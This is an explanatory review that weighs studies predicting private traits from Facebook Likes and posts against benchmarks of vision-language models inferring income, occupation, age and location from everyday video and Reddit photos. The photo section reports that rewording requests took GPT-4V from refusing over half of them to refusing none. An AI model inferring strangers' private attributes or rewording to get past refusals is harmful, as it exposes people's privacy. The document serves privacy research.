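# From Likes and Text to Personal Video: Which Findings on Predicting Private Traits Carry Over to Vision-Language Models

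## What is being compared, and how is accuracy measured?

Attribute inference means working out something a person has not stated, such as income or political leaning, from other material about them. Much of the research uses digital footprints, which are records of a person's online activity, such as Likes, posts or browsing history. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted personality, political views, drug use and many other traits from people's Facebook Likes.

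The newer tool is the vision-language model (VLM), an AI model that takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Anyone with access to one can give it a clip and ask what the person who filmed it does for a living. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the main benchmark of such inferences from everyday personal video, meaning footage of ordinary life that a person records, for example on a phone or a wearable camera. The benchmark used 508 clips and covered gender, age, education, marital status, income, location and occupation. It did not cover personality, health or political leaning, so conclusions about those three rely heavily on the older research, which used records such as likes and text.

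### One person, two records

Two records of a hypothetical 34-year-old nurse, Marta, illustrate the comparison. The first is a list of 170 things she has Liked on Facebook, including bands, a running club, a television series and a charity. The second is a one-minute phone video of her kitchen while she makes dinner, with a rota on the fridge, a child's drawing and a view of the street. Neither contains her salary or her score on a personality test. She built up the list over years by deliberately clicking Like, while the video covers a single evening and includes things she never thought about showing to anyone.

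The Likes procedure starts with people who have already supplied the answers. Kosinski and colleagues recruited 58,466 American volunteers through a Facebook application, which gave the researchers their Likes, their profile information and their results on psychological tests. The researchers built a table with a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, and put a 1 wherever that person had Liked that thing and a 0 everywhere else. Such a table is nearly all zeros. They compressed it with singular value decomposition, a technique that replaces thousands of columns with a few components, each a weighted blend of Likes that tend to occur together. For most attributes they kept 100 components. A regression then found the weights that best turned a person's components into the attribute. For age it has the form

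predicted age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

where the Cs are the person's values on the components, and α and the βs are numbers fitted to volunteers of known age. For attributes with two values, such as smoker or non-smoker, they used logistic regression, which turns a similar sum into a probability.

A model can fit the people it was trained on and fail on everyone else, so Kosinski and colleagues tested theirs by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the volunteers into ten parts, fitted the weights on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. Each person's answer was therefore left out when fitting the weights used to predict it. To predict Marta's traits, a researcher would compute her components and apply the weights. The procedure can predict only attributes for which somebody has already collected answers.

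Researchers using a VLM skip this collecting and fitting. Zhang and colleagues gave general-purpose models written instructions and either the full video or a set of still frames, 15 in their standard comparison. The instructions listed the seven attributes and, for all but location, a fixed set of options, such as six age bands and 22 occupations. The model also had to name the visual evidence, state its confidence, and answer "unknown" when the evidence was too weak. The simplest version was zero-shot, meaning the model received no examples or training for the task. The researchers excluded sound, so anything Marta said while cooking would not have counted, but a model might still pick "healthcare professional" because of the rota on the fridge.

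This procedure uses the known answers only at the end, to score the VLM's guesses. Any link the VLM makes between a rota and a hospital comes from its general training on huge collections of images and text, and nobody fitted that link to people like Marta. The Likes study, by contrast, fitted the links between Likes and traits to people like those whose traits it predicted.

### Traits, states and facts

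Psychologists usually describe personality with the Big Five, five traits that are each measured on a scale. Openness is curiosity and a taste for new ideas; conscientiousness is self-control and attention to detail; extraversion is sociability and energy; agreeableness is kindness and cooperation; neuroticism is a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. A trait score describes how someone tends to be over a long period, whereas a state, such as being cheerful or exhausted tonight, is temporary. Occupation and marital status are facts that can change, but on any given day there is a definite answer.

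These differences matter because a record can suit one kind of attribute and not another. Kosinski and colleagues predicted satisfaction with life rather badly. Their explanation was that the questionnaire picks up mood on the day as well as lasting happiness, while Likes accumulate over a longer time and may help predict only the lasting part. A one-minute kitchen video has the opposite problem. It may well show that Marta is in a good mood, but if a model scores her as an extravert on that basis, the score reflects a temporary state rather than a lasting trait.

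Political leaning and health do not fit clearly into any of these groups. Hinds and Joinson (2018), in *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, reviewed 327 studies and noted that political orientation varies in strength and shifts over time, although most of the studies sorted people into two, three or four categories. Health is also hard to place because the term can cover a lifelong diagnosis or a week of flu.

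### What the scores mean

For anything scored on a scale, the usual measure of accuracy is the correlation (r), which measures how closely predicted and measured scores move together, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Suppose five people score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on an extraversion questionnaire and a model predicts 4, 1, 2, 3 and 5, in that order. The correlation is 0.4, about what Kosinski and colleagues reported for their best-predicted personality traits, even though the model ranks the least extraverted person second highest. Adding ten points to every prediction would leave r at 0.4, because correlation doesn't measure whether predictions are too high or too low overall.

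When a model predicts which of two groups people belong to, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose a model scores nine people on how likely they are to smoke. The four smokers get 40, 60, 80 and 90, and the five non-smokers get 10, 20, 30, 50 and 70. The smoker has the higher score in 17 of the 20 possible pairs of a smoker and a non-smoker, so the AUC is 17/20, or 0.85.

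Percentage correct is the share of people the model puts in the right group. Calculating it from those nine scores requires a cut-off. If everybody above 45 counts as a smoker, the model is right about six of the nine people, or 67%. A cut-off of 35 gives the best possible result, seven right, or 78%. So although the model's AUC for these people is 0.85, it cannot classify 85% of them correctly.

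AUC is easy to mistake for the share of people classified correctly, because the abstract of the 2013 study reports that the model "correctly discriminates" between Democrats and Republicans "in 85% of cases". That figure is an AUC, which means that when the model is given one Democrat and one Republican chosen at random, it can tell which is which 85% of the time. It doesn't measure how often the model would be right about a single person, with no one to compare them to.

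Percentage correct can also mislead when one group is much larger than the other. In a room of 100 people, 90 of them right-handed, always answering "right-handed" scores 90% without using any information about anybody. In the religion sample of the Likes data, 90% of users were Christian and the rest Muslim, and the model's AUC was 0.82. That is far better than always answering "Christian", which gives everyone the same score and so has an AUC of 0.5. Misreading 0.82 as "82% correct" would make the model seem worse than that constant answer, which is right for 90% of users. An AUC compares one person from each group, so the sizes of the groups matter little. *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation* tested this on six models and found that the AUC stayed mostly flat as the smaller group's share changed, with minor fluctuations when that share was extremely low.

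Each percentage in the video benchmark should be compared with the score from always giving the most common answer. For marital status, 51.63% of the true answers were "single", so answering "single" every time would have scored higher than the human judges recruited by Zhang and colleagues, who scored 47.56%. A model that scores 60% on this attribute is only about eight points above that constant answer, though it is 35 points above the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

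A model can have high accuracy on the cases it answers while answering very few, so the abstention rate, the share of cases in which it answers "unknown", also matters. In the benchmark, one model was right on 76.86% of the occupation cases it answered, but it abstained on 96.5% of them overall, so it gave fewer than three right answers per hundred cases. The few cases it answered were probably the easy ones. They may also have had a different mix of occupations from the whole set, in which case the score for always giving the most common answer has to be recalculated for those cases alone.

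Test-retest stability is the correlation between two results for the same people at different times. If a model rates five people's extraversion as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from videos they made in March, and as 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 from videos they made in September, the stability is 0.8. Stable ratings can still be wrong, since a model that treats every tidy kitchen as a sign of conscientiousness will make the same mistake both times. Ratings may differ because the person has changed, because the September video shows a different room, or because the model's output varies. Zhang and colleagues ran their model with a setting that leaves some randomness in the output, so it could give two different answers for the same clip. Questionnaires are not perfectly stable either, which limits how closely any prediction can match them.

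All this makes it hard to compare results even for a single attribute, such as income. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted income from the Likes and posts of 2,623 Americans with a correlation of up to 0.43. The video benchmark reports how often a model chose the correct monthly income band out of six. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without the individual predictions, so the two figures do not show whether Facebook data or video predicts income better.

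### Where the right answers come from

Each of these scores measures agreement with a source that the researchers treat as the truth. In one study, Kosinski and colleagues took personality from a 20-item questionnaire, smoking from an online survey, and political views and religion from fields that users had filled in on their profiles. Someone assigned ethnic origin by looking at profile pictures, so a prediction of it counts as correct when it matches that person's judgement.

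For personality, the choice of source changes what is being predicted. Self-reported personality consists of trait scores from a questionnaire the person filled in, while apparent personality consists of trait scores given by strangers who saw a clip of the person. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes research in which observers rated the personalities of people they had never met by looking at their empty offices. In that research, conscientiousness was associated with neatness. A model that scores Marta as conscientious because her worktop is clean may closely match the ratings of strangers who reason the same way, yet differ from the scores on her own questionnaire.

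Profile fields are easy to collect but unreliable. Hinds and Joinson cite a study of Twitter in which 34% of users gave no location, while others entered places such as "Justin Bieber's heart". The source of the label also affects who ends up in the test. In another study they describe, a model identified political side with 91% accuracy for US politicians, 84% for users who stated their leaning in their accounts, and 68% for ordinary users whose leaning the researchers had worked out from their tweets. People who announce their politics are easier to classify, so a study that uses those announcements as labels will overstate how well its model works on ordinary users.

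For health, medical records are useful because a clinician made the diagnosis. But they leave out people who never saw a clinician, so a model could correctly identify an undiagnosed person's condition and be scored as wrong. The video benchmark avoided most of these problems by using only demographic categories collected from the contributors themselves.

### What must be alike

When the Likes findings were published in 2013, Kosinski said on a University of Cambridge news page that they "apply to a wider range of online behaviours". The paper's reasoning is that a Like for a band holds much the same information as a record of songs played or a web search for the artist. That argument is sensible for records with similar content, but it does not obviously extend to personal video, such as footage of a kitchen.

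According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), a test score supports a claim about new cases of the same kind if the test data are independent of the model, come from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Cross-validation supports such a claim for Likes, at least for people like the volunteers. A claim about a different test also needs evidence that performance holds up when the data and the problem change, which it often doesn't. Researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, by following the original procedure. Existing models kept the same ranking but did 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, even though these were very similar to the old ones.

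The list of things that can differ is a familiar one in experimental science. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) names persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one specific configuration. For the two studies here, the configurations look like this:

| | Likes (Kosinski and colleagues) | Everyday video (Zhang and colleagues) |
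|---|---|---|
| People | 58,466 volunteers in the United States | 58 contributors in China |
| Record | Likes built up over time | Clips with a median length of 26 seconds |
| Method | Weights fitted to people with known answers | General model, no training on labelled people |
| Attributes | Personality, politics, religion, substance use, demographics | Seven demographic and social facts |
| Source of truth | Questionnaires, surveys, profile fields, photographs | Categories collected from contributors |
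| Measure | Correlation, AUC | Percentage correct, abstention rate |

No row matches, and the mismatch in attributes is the hardest to deal with. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that separate pieces of evidence may combine, may support only a narrower claim, or may concern different objects. A good result for openness from Likes and a good result for occupation from video concern different objects, so together they do not produce a result for openness from video.

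Two settings never match completely, but a difference matters only if it would change the result. How much has to match also depends on the claim. The claim that a VLM can predict openness from home video at r = 0.43, because that was the figure for Likes, would require a match on every row or evidence that the mismatches are harmless. The claim that openness is easier to predict than agreeableness requires less. That ordering could survive a change of method, provided that kitchens contain clues to openness, as lists of favourite bands do. The claim that home video carries some information about openness requires only that such clues exist and that a model can use them, but it doesn't imply any particular accuracy. For each attribute, we therefore need to know which differences between Likes and video would change the result, and whether anyone has tested their effect.

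## How accurately did likes and text predict personality and demographics?

From Facebook Likes, Kosinski and colleagues predicted demographic facts well and personality moderately. For attributes with two values they reported these results:

| Attribute | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 |
| Male or female | 0.93 |
| Gay or heterosexual, men | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
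| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Gay or heterosexual, women | 0.75 |
| Relationship status; use of alcohol, drugs or cigarettes | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| Parents still together when the person was 21 | 0.60 |

The samples behind these figures included 57,505 people for gender, but only 856 for drug use and 766 for parents' separation. With so few people, a model with 100 components could easily fit chance patterns, so the researchers used only 30 components for drug use, sexual orientation and parents' separation. The results refer to Democrats and Republicans, but the political sample consisted of 9,752 people who described themselves as liberal or conservative.

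Few of the Likes behind these predictions explicitly revealed the trait. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had Liked an explicitly gay page, such as one for gay marriage. The model mostly combined weak evidence from many popular pages, such as "Britney Spears" or "Desperate Housewives". Some of the links have no obvious explanation. For example, a Like for "Curly Fries" was one of the best predictors of high intelligence.

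Among attributes measured on a scale, age had the highest correlation between predicted and actual values, at 0.75. The correlations were 0.52 for the density of a person's network of friends, 0.47 for its size, 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.39 for intelligence. They were about 0.30 for the other three personality traits and 0.17 for satisfaction with life.

A rough conversion puts these correlations on the same scale as the table. Suppose that predicted and actual scores together follow a bell-shaped distribution. Then the chance that the model ranks a random person from the upper half of the scale above a random person from the lower half is

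AUC = ½ + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

This formula gives 0.86 for age, 0.70 for openness, 0.64 for a trait with r = 0.30, and 0.58 for satisfaction with life. Openness was thus predicted about as accurately as smoking and relationship status, and much less accurately than gender. However, the limited stability of questionnaire scores lowers the personality figures but not the gender figure.

### Did Likes match the questionnaire on openness?

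The 2013 abstract makes a stronger claim about openness, that the prediction's accuracy is "close to the test–retest accuracy of a standard personality test". This compares the 0.43 correlation between predicted and measured openness with the 0.50 correlation between people's openness scores the first and second time they took the questionnaire. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that a user's Likes are roughly as informative about openness as their test score.

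But 0.50 is low for a personality test. Retest correlations for Big Five questionnaires typically range from 0.65 to 0.85 (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014, *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language*). The 20-item questionnaire had only about four items per trait.

To see what a noisy test does to the comparison, treat each score as the sum of a stable trait and some noise, such as a careless answer or a passing mood. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the retest correlation equals the share of the variation in scores that comes from the trait. Here that share is half. A perfect predictor, one that knew everybody's true openness, still couldn't foresee the noise, and its correlation with a single set of scores would be the square root of that share:

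√0.50 ≈ 0.71

The Likes model reached 0.43, about 60% of this ceiling. The ceiling is approximate because some people's openness may have really changed between the two tests. If so, the test was less noisy than 0.50 implies, the ceiling is higher, and the model reached a smaller part of it.

For openness, one sitting of this questionnaire has a correlation of 0.71 with the underlying trait, and the Likes model has a correlation of about 0.61 with it (0.43 divided by 0.71), so Likes do come fairly close to this particular test. A better test, with a retest correlation of 0.80, would have a correlation of 0.89 with the trait. The same Likes model would then have a correlation of about 0.54 with the test scores (0.61 × 0.89), compared with 0.80 for a second sitting. Likes came close to the questionnaire on openness largely because the questionnaire measured openness poorly. For the other traits,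 the predictions reached only about half of the retest figure.

### Posts instead of Likes

Park and colleagues predicted the same five traits from Facebook status messages. They used over 15 million messages from 71,556 users who had each written at least 1,000 words. They trained on 66,732 of these users and tested on the other 4,824.

The researchers drew their predictors from the messages themselves rather than from a list of words that psychologists thought relevant. A program counted every word, emoticon and common phrase. It also grouped words that tend to occur in the same messages into 2,000 topics, one of which contained "human", "spiritual", "existence" and "universe". This gave 51,060 measurements per person. The researchers dropped those with little relation to the trait, compressed the rest to 5,106, and fitted a ridge regression, which keeps the weights small so that chance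 patterns in the training data have less effect.

For the 4,824 users the model had not seen, its predictions correlated with self-reported personality at 0.38 on average. The correlation was highest for openness (0.43), followed by extraversion (0.42), conscientiousness (0.37), and agreeableness and neuroticism (both 0.35). The words that predicted extraversion make sense, with "party" and "stoked" indicating high extraversion and "computer" and "chemistry" indicating low.

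The quality of the questionnaire mattered here too. The average was 0.34 among users who had taken a 20-item version and 0.41 among those who had taken a 100-item version. These were different people, so the longer test may not account for the whole gap, but its direction is consistent with the ceiling argument. However, accuracy was no higher among the 348 users who had also taken a 336-item questionnaire.

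The model also had trouble telling some traits apart, which the average of 0.38 does not show. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of only 0.17 in the questionnaires but 0.44 in the predictions. This is probably because both predictions drew on some of the same words. "Great" and "wonderful" raised both scores, and swearing lowered them. The model was therefore partly measuring how pleasant a user's language was in general, and a punctual user who swears a lot would still tend to get a low score for conscientiousness.

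Park and colleagues also compared the predictions with measures other than personality questionnaire scores. Predicted extraversion correlated at 0.23 with a user's number of Facebook friends, compared with 0.18 for self-reported extraversion. For satisfaction with life, the correlation was 0.13 for the prediction and 0.24 for the self-report. Self-reports usually did better, but most of the outside measures were also self-reports, so a person who likes to give cheerful answers would score higher on both, raising the correlation between them. The predictions did not have this advantage. They were also fairly stable over six-month intervals.

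### Income

The income study by Matz and colleagues compared Likes and posts from the same people. Likes alone predicted income with a correlation of 0.27, and posts alone with 0.41. Using both raised the correlation only to 0.43, even though the average participant had 822 Likes, far more than users in the 2013 data.

People with high incomes wrote about flights, beaches and Las Vegas. People with low incomes wrote more about themselves and used more slang and swear words. These clues may partly reflect education or occupation, so the researchers also tested how well the information on an ordinary form predicts income. Age, gender, ethnicity, education, industry and the average income of the person's zip code together gave a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the Facebook data. Adding Likes to the form information did not improve the correlation, while adding posts raised it to 0.48.

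So a Facebook record could replace a missing form, and posts added information beyond the form. The study compared its predictions with the income people reported for 2014. Of the 7,180 people who answered the survey, 2,623 remained after the researchers removed those who failed an attention check, shared a Facebook account with another entry or had too little data. The accuracy therefore applies to fairly active users, and the sample skewed towards low incomes.

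### Averages over many studies

A single study can report high accuracy by chance, so pooled results are a better guide. Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, put the typical correlation for personality between about 0.3 and 0.4.

Azucar, Marengo and Settanni (2018), in *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media*, found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. Some of the studies they pooled built no model and only correlated a single measure of activity with personality. Marengo and Montag (2020), in *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits via Facebook Data Mining*, excluded such studies and covered only Facebook. They calculated an average of 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.43) from 107 results in 23 studies. Hinds and Joinson, whose earlier review dealt with demographic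 attributes, published the broadest of the three, *Digital data and personality* (2024). It covers 534 results from 42 studies, on several platforms and kinds of data, and gives an average of 0.30 for computer predictions.

These averages agree partly because they draw on overlapping data. Marengo and Montag took 14 of their 21 papers from the 2018 analysis, and 17 of their 23 studies used data from myPersonality, the Facebook application through which Kosinski and colleagues and Park and colleagues both recruited their volunteers. Marengo and Montag found almost no variation attributable to the data source, but with so few studies from other sources, a real difference would have been hard to detect.

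Individual results also varied widely around the averages. One study of 250 myPersonality users reported correlations between 0.59 and 0.71, but it did not test its model on people left out of the fitting, which may explain such high correlations in a small study. Across all 23 studies, however, Marengo and Montag found no significant difference in accuracy between those that cross-validated and those that did not. Accuracy was higher in studies that combined several types of record or used demographic facts such as age and gender. Unlike in the income study, accuracy did not differ significantly between Likes and language.

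### Did computers judge better than people?

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) compared a model's predictions from Facebook Likes with ratings by Facebook friends. The 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire, and some of their friends filled in a questionnaire about them. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' self-reports, compared with 0.49 for the friends' ratings.

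Park and colleagues had made a similar comparison with language. For 745 users whom friends had also rated, the model averaged 0.39 and the friends 0.32, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model was clearly ahead only on openness. The friends' ratings were also noisy because they were based on just two items per trait. Park and colleagues noted that people who know someone well usually reach 0.40 to 0.60, so their model was probably a slightly worse judge than a good friend.

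The pooled results favour people. *Digital data and personality* also combines studies of human judgement, with 24,124 people in 30 samples. The averages run from 0.38 for neuroticism to 0.57 for openness, so even the trait that people judged worst is above the 0.30 for computers. This is not a direct contest, since the studies of people and the studies of computers had different participants and gave the judges different things to look at. The computer average also takes in weak models along with strong ones. (The authors report that several kinds of data, including video, lowered it.)

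Compared with these averages, the friends in the 2015 study did about as well as human judges usually do. The computer's 0.56 is unusual, at nearly twice the pooled figure. Marengo and Montag list the same study with correlations of 0.38 to 0.51 for the five traits, on 1,919 people, which average about 0.43. The 0.43 and the 0.56 cannot both be plain averages for the same group of people. Until someone explains the gap, 0.56 is a poor number to compare with ordinary correlations from other work. With an average of 0.43, the model would not have beaten the friends' 0.49.

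The 2015 study's evidence supports the claim that, with enough training data, a model can match or beat a Facebook friend who fills in a short form at judging personality. This is a narrower claim than the one in the study's title. The study also reports other results in the computer's favour, including higher agreement between models than between human judges, but models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

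### Language models with no training on labelled people

All the models described so far learned from thousands of people who had taken a personality test. A large language model can make predictions from text without that training, as a VLM does with video, so its results are the closest earlier comparison for predictions from video.

Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,000 adults from the myPersonality data. They gave each model a person's 200 most recent status updates in batches of 20 and asked it to rate the text from 1 to 5 on each Big Five trait. They did this three times and averaged the ratings. The ratings' mean correlation with scores on a 100-item questionnaire was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4.

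| Trait | Likes, trained model (Kosinski and colleagues) | Posts, trained model (Park and colleagues) | Facebook data, pooled (Marengo and Montag) | Posts, GPT-4 without training (Peters and Matz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Agreeableness | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
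| Neuroticism | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Training on labelled people improved accuracy, but GPT-4 reached most of that accuracy without it. From its general training, it had apparently learned links between language and personality that also hold, to some extent, for Facebook users.

The correlations do not reflect some systematic errors. Both models rated people as less conscientious, less agreeable and more neurotic than those people rated themselves. Women scored slightly higher than men on agreeableness in the questionnaires, but the gap was far larger in the models' ratings. GPT-4 also rated women higher on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, but not on neuroticism, where the questionnaires did show a difference. The models ranked people about equally well within each gender, so the errors affected the level of the scores more than their order.

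For 68 of the users, Peters and Matz also had ratings from friends. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.28 on average with the friends' ratings, about the same as the 0.30 between the friends' ratings and the users' own. On conscientiousness, the models' and friends' ratings agreed with each other more than either agreed with the users' own. A sample of 68 gives only weak evidence, but the results fit the idea that a model without specific training rates people partly as an onlooker would, and that its ratings reflect apparent personality as well as self-reported personality.

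*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) reviews a number of later tests, which gave mixed results. When Peters, Cerf and Matz had 600 Americans chat with GPT-4, the correlations reached about 0.45 if the chatbot was told to assess the user's personality, and were lowest if it acted as a neutral assistant. A chatbot that can ask questions has an advantage over one that only reads existing posts. In a study of 155 Czech participants who each wrote four short texts, GPT-4 rated them less accurately than their partners or two outside raters did, and it often rated people "high" on a trait but seldom "low". In a study of 15-minute interviews with 102 people, the correlations for GPT-4 and a smaller version of it were mostly around zero or negative, and only agreeableness did better, at 0.25. The two models' ratings correlated with each other at 0.50 or more, so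 they reflected something consistent in the interviews that had little to do with the questionnaire scores. The questionnaire had only ten items, which would have lowered the correlations, though hardly to zero.

Di Cursi and colleagues ran 135 experiments with GPT-4 and four small open models on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. The models classified each trait as present or absent. To pass, a model needed an F1 score of at least 0.5 for both "present" and "absent". F1 falls when a model misses members of a group or wrongly includes outsiders. Only 13 of the 135 experiments met this low threshold. The researchers considered just one of the 13 properly balanced, and concluded that such models are not yet suitable for predicting personality from text.

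That verdict sounds much harsher than the one from Peters and Matz, but some of the difference comes from the measure used, since a "moderate" correlation and a disappointing percentage can describe much the same performance. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.31 means that the model puts about 60% of people on the correct side of the middle, compared with 50% for guessing. The best earlier systems for yes-or-no predictions, which Di Cursi and colleagues used as their benchmark, also scored around 60%.

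Peters and Matz also had longer texts to work with, around 3,400 words per person, whereas half of the Reddit texts had 25 words or fewer. A yes-or-no format also lowers the score of a model that ranks people sensibly but labels a trait "present" too often.

More detailed instructions have brought only limited gains. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) uses a prompt instructing the model to summarise the emotional tone, pick out clues to each trait and justify its scores before giving them. Di Cursi and colleagues instead tried prompts that described each trait and listed matching adjectives. These almost eliminated unusable answers and helped some of the weaker models, but also made the models more likely to find the trait in everyone.

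Asking GPT-4 to state its confidence did not solve the problem either, because that confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy when Piastra and Catellani tested it on essays and other texts. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) reports Piastra and Catellani's correlations as roughly 0.25 to 0.40, but Di Cursi and colleagues report the best of them as 0.25 to 0.29.

The models in these tests are old by the standards of late 2026, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. A better model might extract more information from the same posts, but noise in the questionnaire would still limit its measured accuracy, and it could not infer traits that people's posts don't express.

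Even among studies of text, the order of traits from easiest to hardest to predict varies. In the pooled Facebook results, extraversion was the easiest and agreeableness the hardest. GPT-4 predicted both equally well in the Peters and Matz study, and in the experiments by Di Cursi and colleagues, agreeableness was among the easiest and extraversion among the hardest. Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. But if the order can change with the method even when the material is still text, the order found with Likes is weak evidence about which traits a VLM would predict most accurately from a video.

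## How accurately do vision-language models infer attributes from everyday video?

### Photographs first

Researchers tested VLMs on photographs before they turned to video. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used pictures posted on Reddit, most of which did not show the person who posted them. The researchers labelled each picture with whatever they could infer about the poster, such as sex, age, income or place of residence. They then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that the comments contradicted. The best of the seven models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4V, got 77.6% of the remaining 554 labels right. Its accuracy was lowest for income (46.3%) and highest for sex (94.5%), and it was 77.4% for occupation.

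These scores are high partly because of how the researchers chose the labels. If a photograph contained no clue to the owner's job, they recorded no job for it, so that photograph could not lower the model's score for jobs. The 77.6% therefore measures how often GPT-4V reached the same conclusion as the researchers, who had unlimited time and a search engine, not how often an ordinary photograph reveals these attributes. The scoring was also generous in places. GPT-4V's 87.0% for place of residence includes answers that named only the right country, and it matched the full detail of the label in 58.4% of cases.

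GPT-4V's accuracy depended heavily on how the request was worded. With the plainest wording, it refused more than half of the requests and got only 20.6% of the labels right, but with other wording it refused none and got 77.6% right. It scored 76.4% even on pictures that showed no part of a person. Labelling the whole set cost $12 and took the model five minutes, while the researchers needed about 40 hours. Tömekçe and colleagues expected later models to score higher, because models that did better on a general test of visual reasoning also did better on this one.

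### The benchmark of 508 clips

Zhang and colleagues did not filter their video clips in this way. The 58 contributors described themselves, so each clip has a right answer for every attribute, even if nothing in the clip points to it. That makes the task harder than the one with photographs. It is also closer to what happens when somebody picks a clip from a stranger's social media account, since these clips came from social media accounts. But the contributors knew what the study was for, and Zhang and colleagues warn that some may have submitted clips with less personal information.

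The researchers listed seven models: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, and Qwen-VL-Max, Qwen-VL-Plus and Qwen2.5-VL-72B from Alibaba. For comparison, they recruited 60 people with an average age of 23. Each person judged ten clips under the same instructions, with no time limit.

Some of the 60 people mentioned sounds and speech when they explained their answers, so they may have had information that the models, which received no sound, lacked. *HearSay Benchmark* (2026) tests whether audio models can infer private attributes from the voice alone.

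These are the results for Qwen-VL-Max, given the full video:

| Attribute | Number of options | Qwen-VL-Max (% right) | People (% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 79.0 | 67.1 |
| Age | 6 | 49.9 | 55.7 |
| Education | 5 | 35.7 | 38.0 |
| Marital status | 4 | 66.6 | 47.6 |
| Income | 6 | 18.4 | 22.8 |
| Location | free text | 37.3 | 31.1 |
| Occupation | 22 | 35.1 | 29.9 |

The model was more accurate than people on four attributes and less accurate on three. Random guessing among 22 occupations would be right 4.5% of the time, so 35% accuracy on occupation means either that the clips contained useful clues or that a few occupations were very common among the contributors. On income, the model barely beat the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six bands.

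### What happens when the skipped clips count

Qwen-VL-Max's scores leave out the clips for which it answered "unknown", whereas people answered every time, except on location.

Take gender and imagine 100 clips. The model abstains on about 26 of them and answers the other 74. It gets 79% of those right, which makes about 59 correct answers. People answer all 100 and get 67 right. The general rule is

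share of all clips right = accuracy on answered clips × (1 − abstention rate)

and for all seven attributes it gives the following, in per cent:

| Attribute | Model's abstention rate | Model, all clips | People, all clips | Accuracy the model would need on skipped clips to equal people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25.5 | 58.8 | 67.1 | 32 |
| Age | 19.0 | 40.4 | 55.7 | 80 |
| Education | 29.0 | 25.3 | 38.0 | 44 |
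| Marital status | 63.3 | 24.4 | 47.6 | 37 |
| Income | 26.2 | 13.5 | 22.8 | 35 |
| Location | 25.7 | 27.7 | 20.9 | already ahead |
| Occupation | 24.5 | 26.5 | 29.9 | 14 |

When abstentions count as wrong answers, the model outscores people only on location. People abstained from guessing location on 32.7% of clips, so their score drops from 31.1% to 20.9%.

The correction puts the model at a disadvantage, however, because it counts "unknown" as wrong, while people who had no idea usually guessed and were sometimes right. The last column of the table allows for this. On gender, the model would match people if it got 32% of the skipped clips right. Random guessing would get 50% of them right and raise its overall accuracy to about 72%, higher than people's. On occupation, it would need to get 14% of the skipped clips right, which seems achievable even if those clips were harder, because it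 got 35% right on the clips it answered.

People were better than the model at inferring age, education and income. To catch up, the model would have to do better on the clips it declined to answer than on the clips it answered, which is very unlikely. For marital status, it is unclear whether people or the model would do better. The model could probably reach the necessary 37% on the clips it skipped by answering "single" for all of them, since about half of the true answers were "single".

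### Is "superhuman" the right word?

Zhang and colleagues describe the inferential capabilities of VLMs as "superhuman". For each of seven attributes, they compare the human score with the best score from 13 combinations of model and input, where the input was the full video, a sample of frames or one frame at a time. The best score exceeds the human score on every attribute, but these best scores come from three different models, which mostly reached them by giving answers for few clips.

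Gemini 2.5 Pro, using sampled frames, identified occupation correctly in 68.3% of the clips it answered, more than double the human score. But it abstained on 56.8% of the clips, so it was right on 29.5% of all clips, compared with 29.9% for people. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the top score for marital status, 88.3%, but it abstained on 89.6% of the clips and was right on only about one in eleven. Of the seven top scores, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet's for education stays above the human score when abstentions count as wrong, at 40.8% against 38.0%.

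Qwen-VL-Plus allows a fairer comparison because it abstained on fewer than 9% of clips for five of the attributes. Over all clips, it slightly beat untrained people on education (38.5% against 38.0%), income (25.0% against 22.8%) and occupation (31.9% against 29.9%). It did much worse on age (37.4% against 55.7%) and somewhat worse on location (15.5% against 20.9%).

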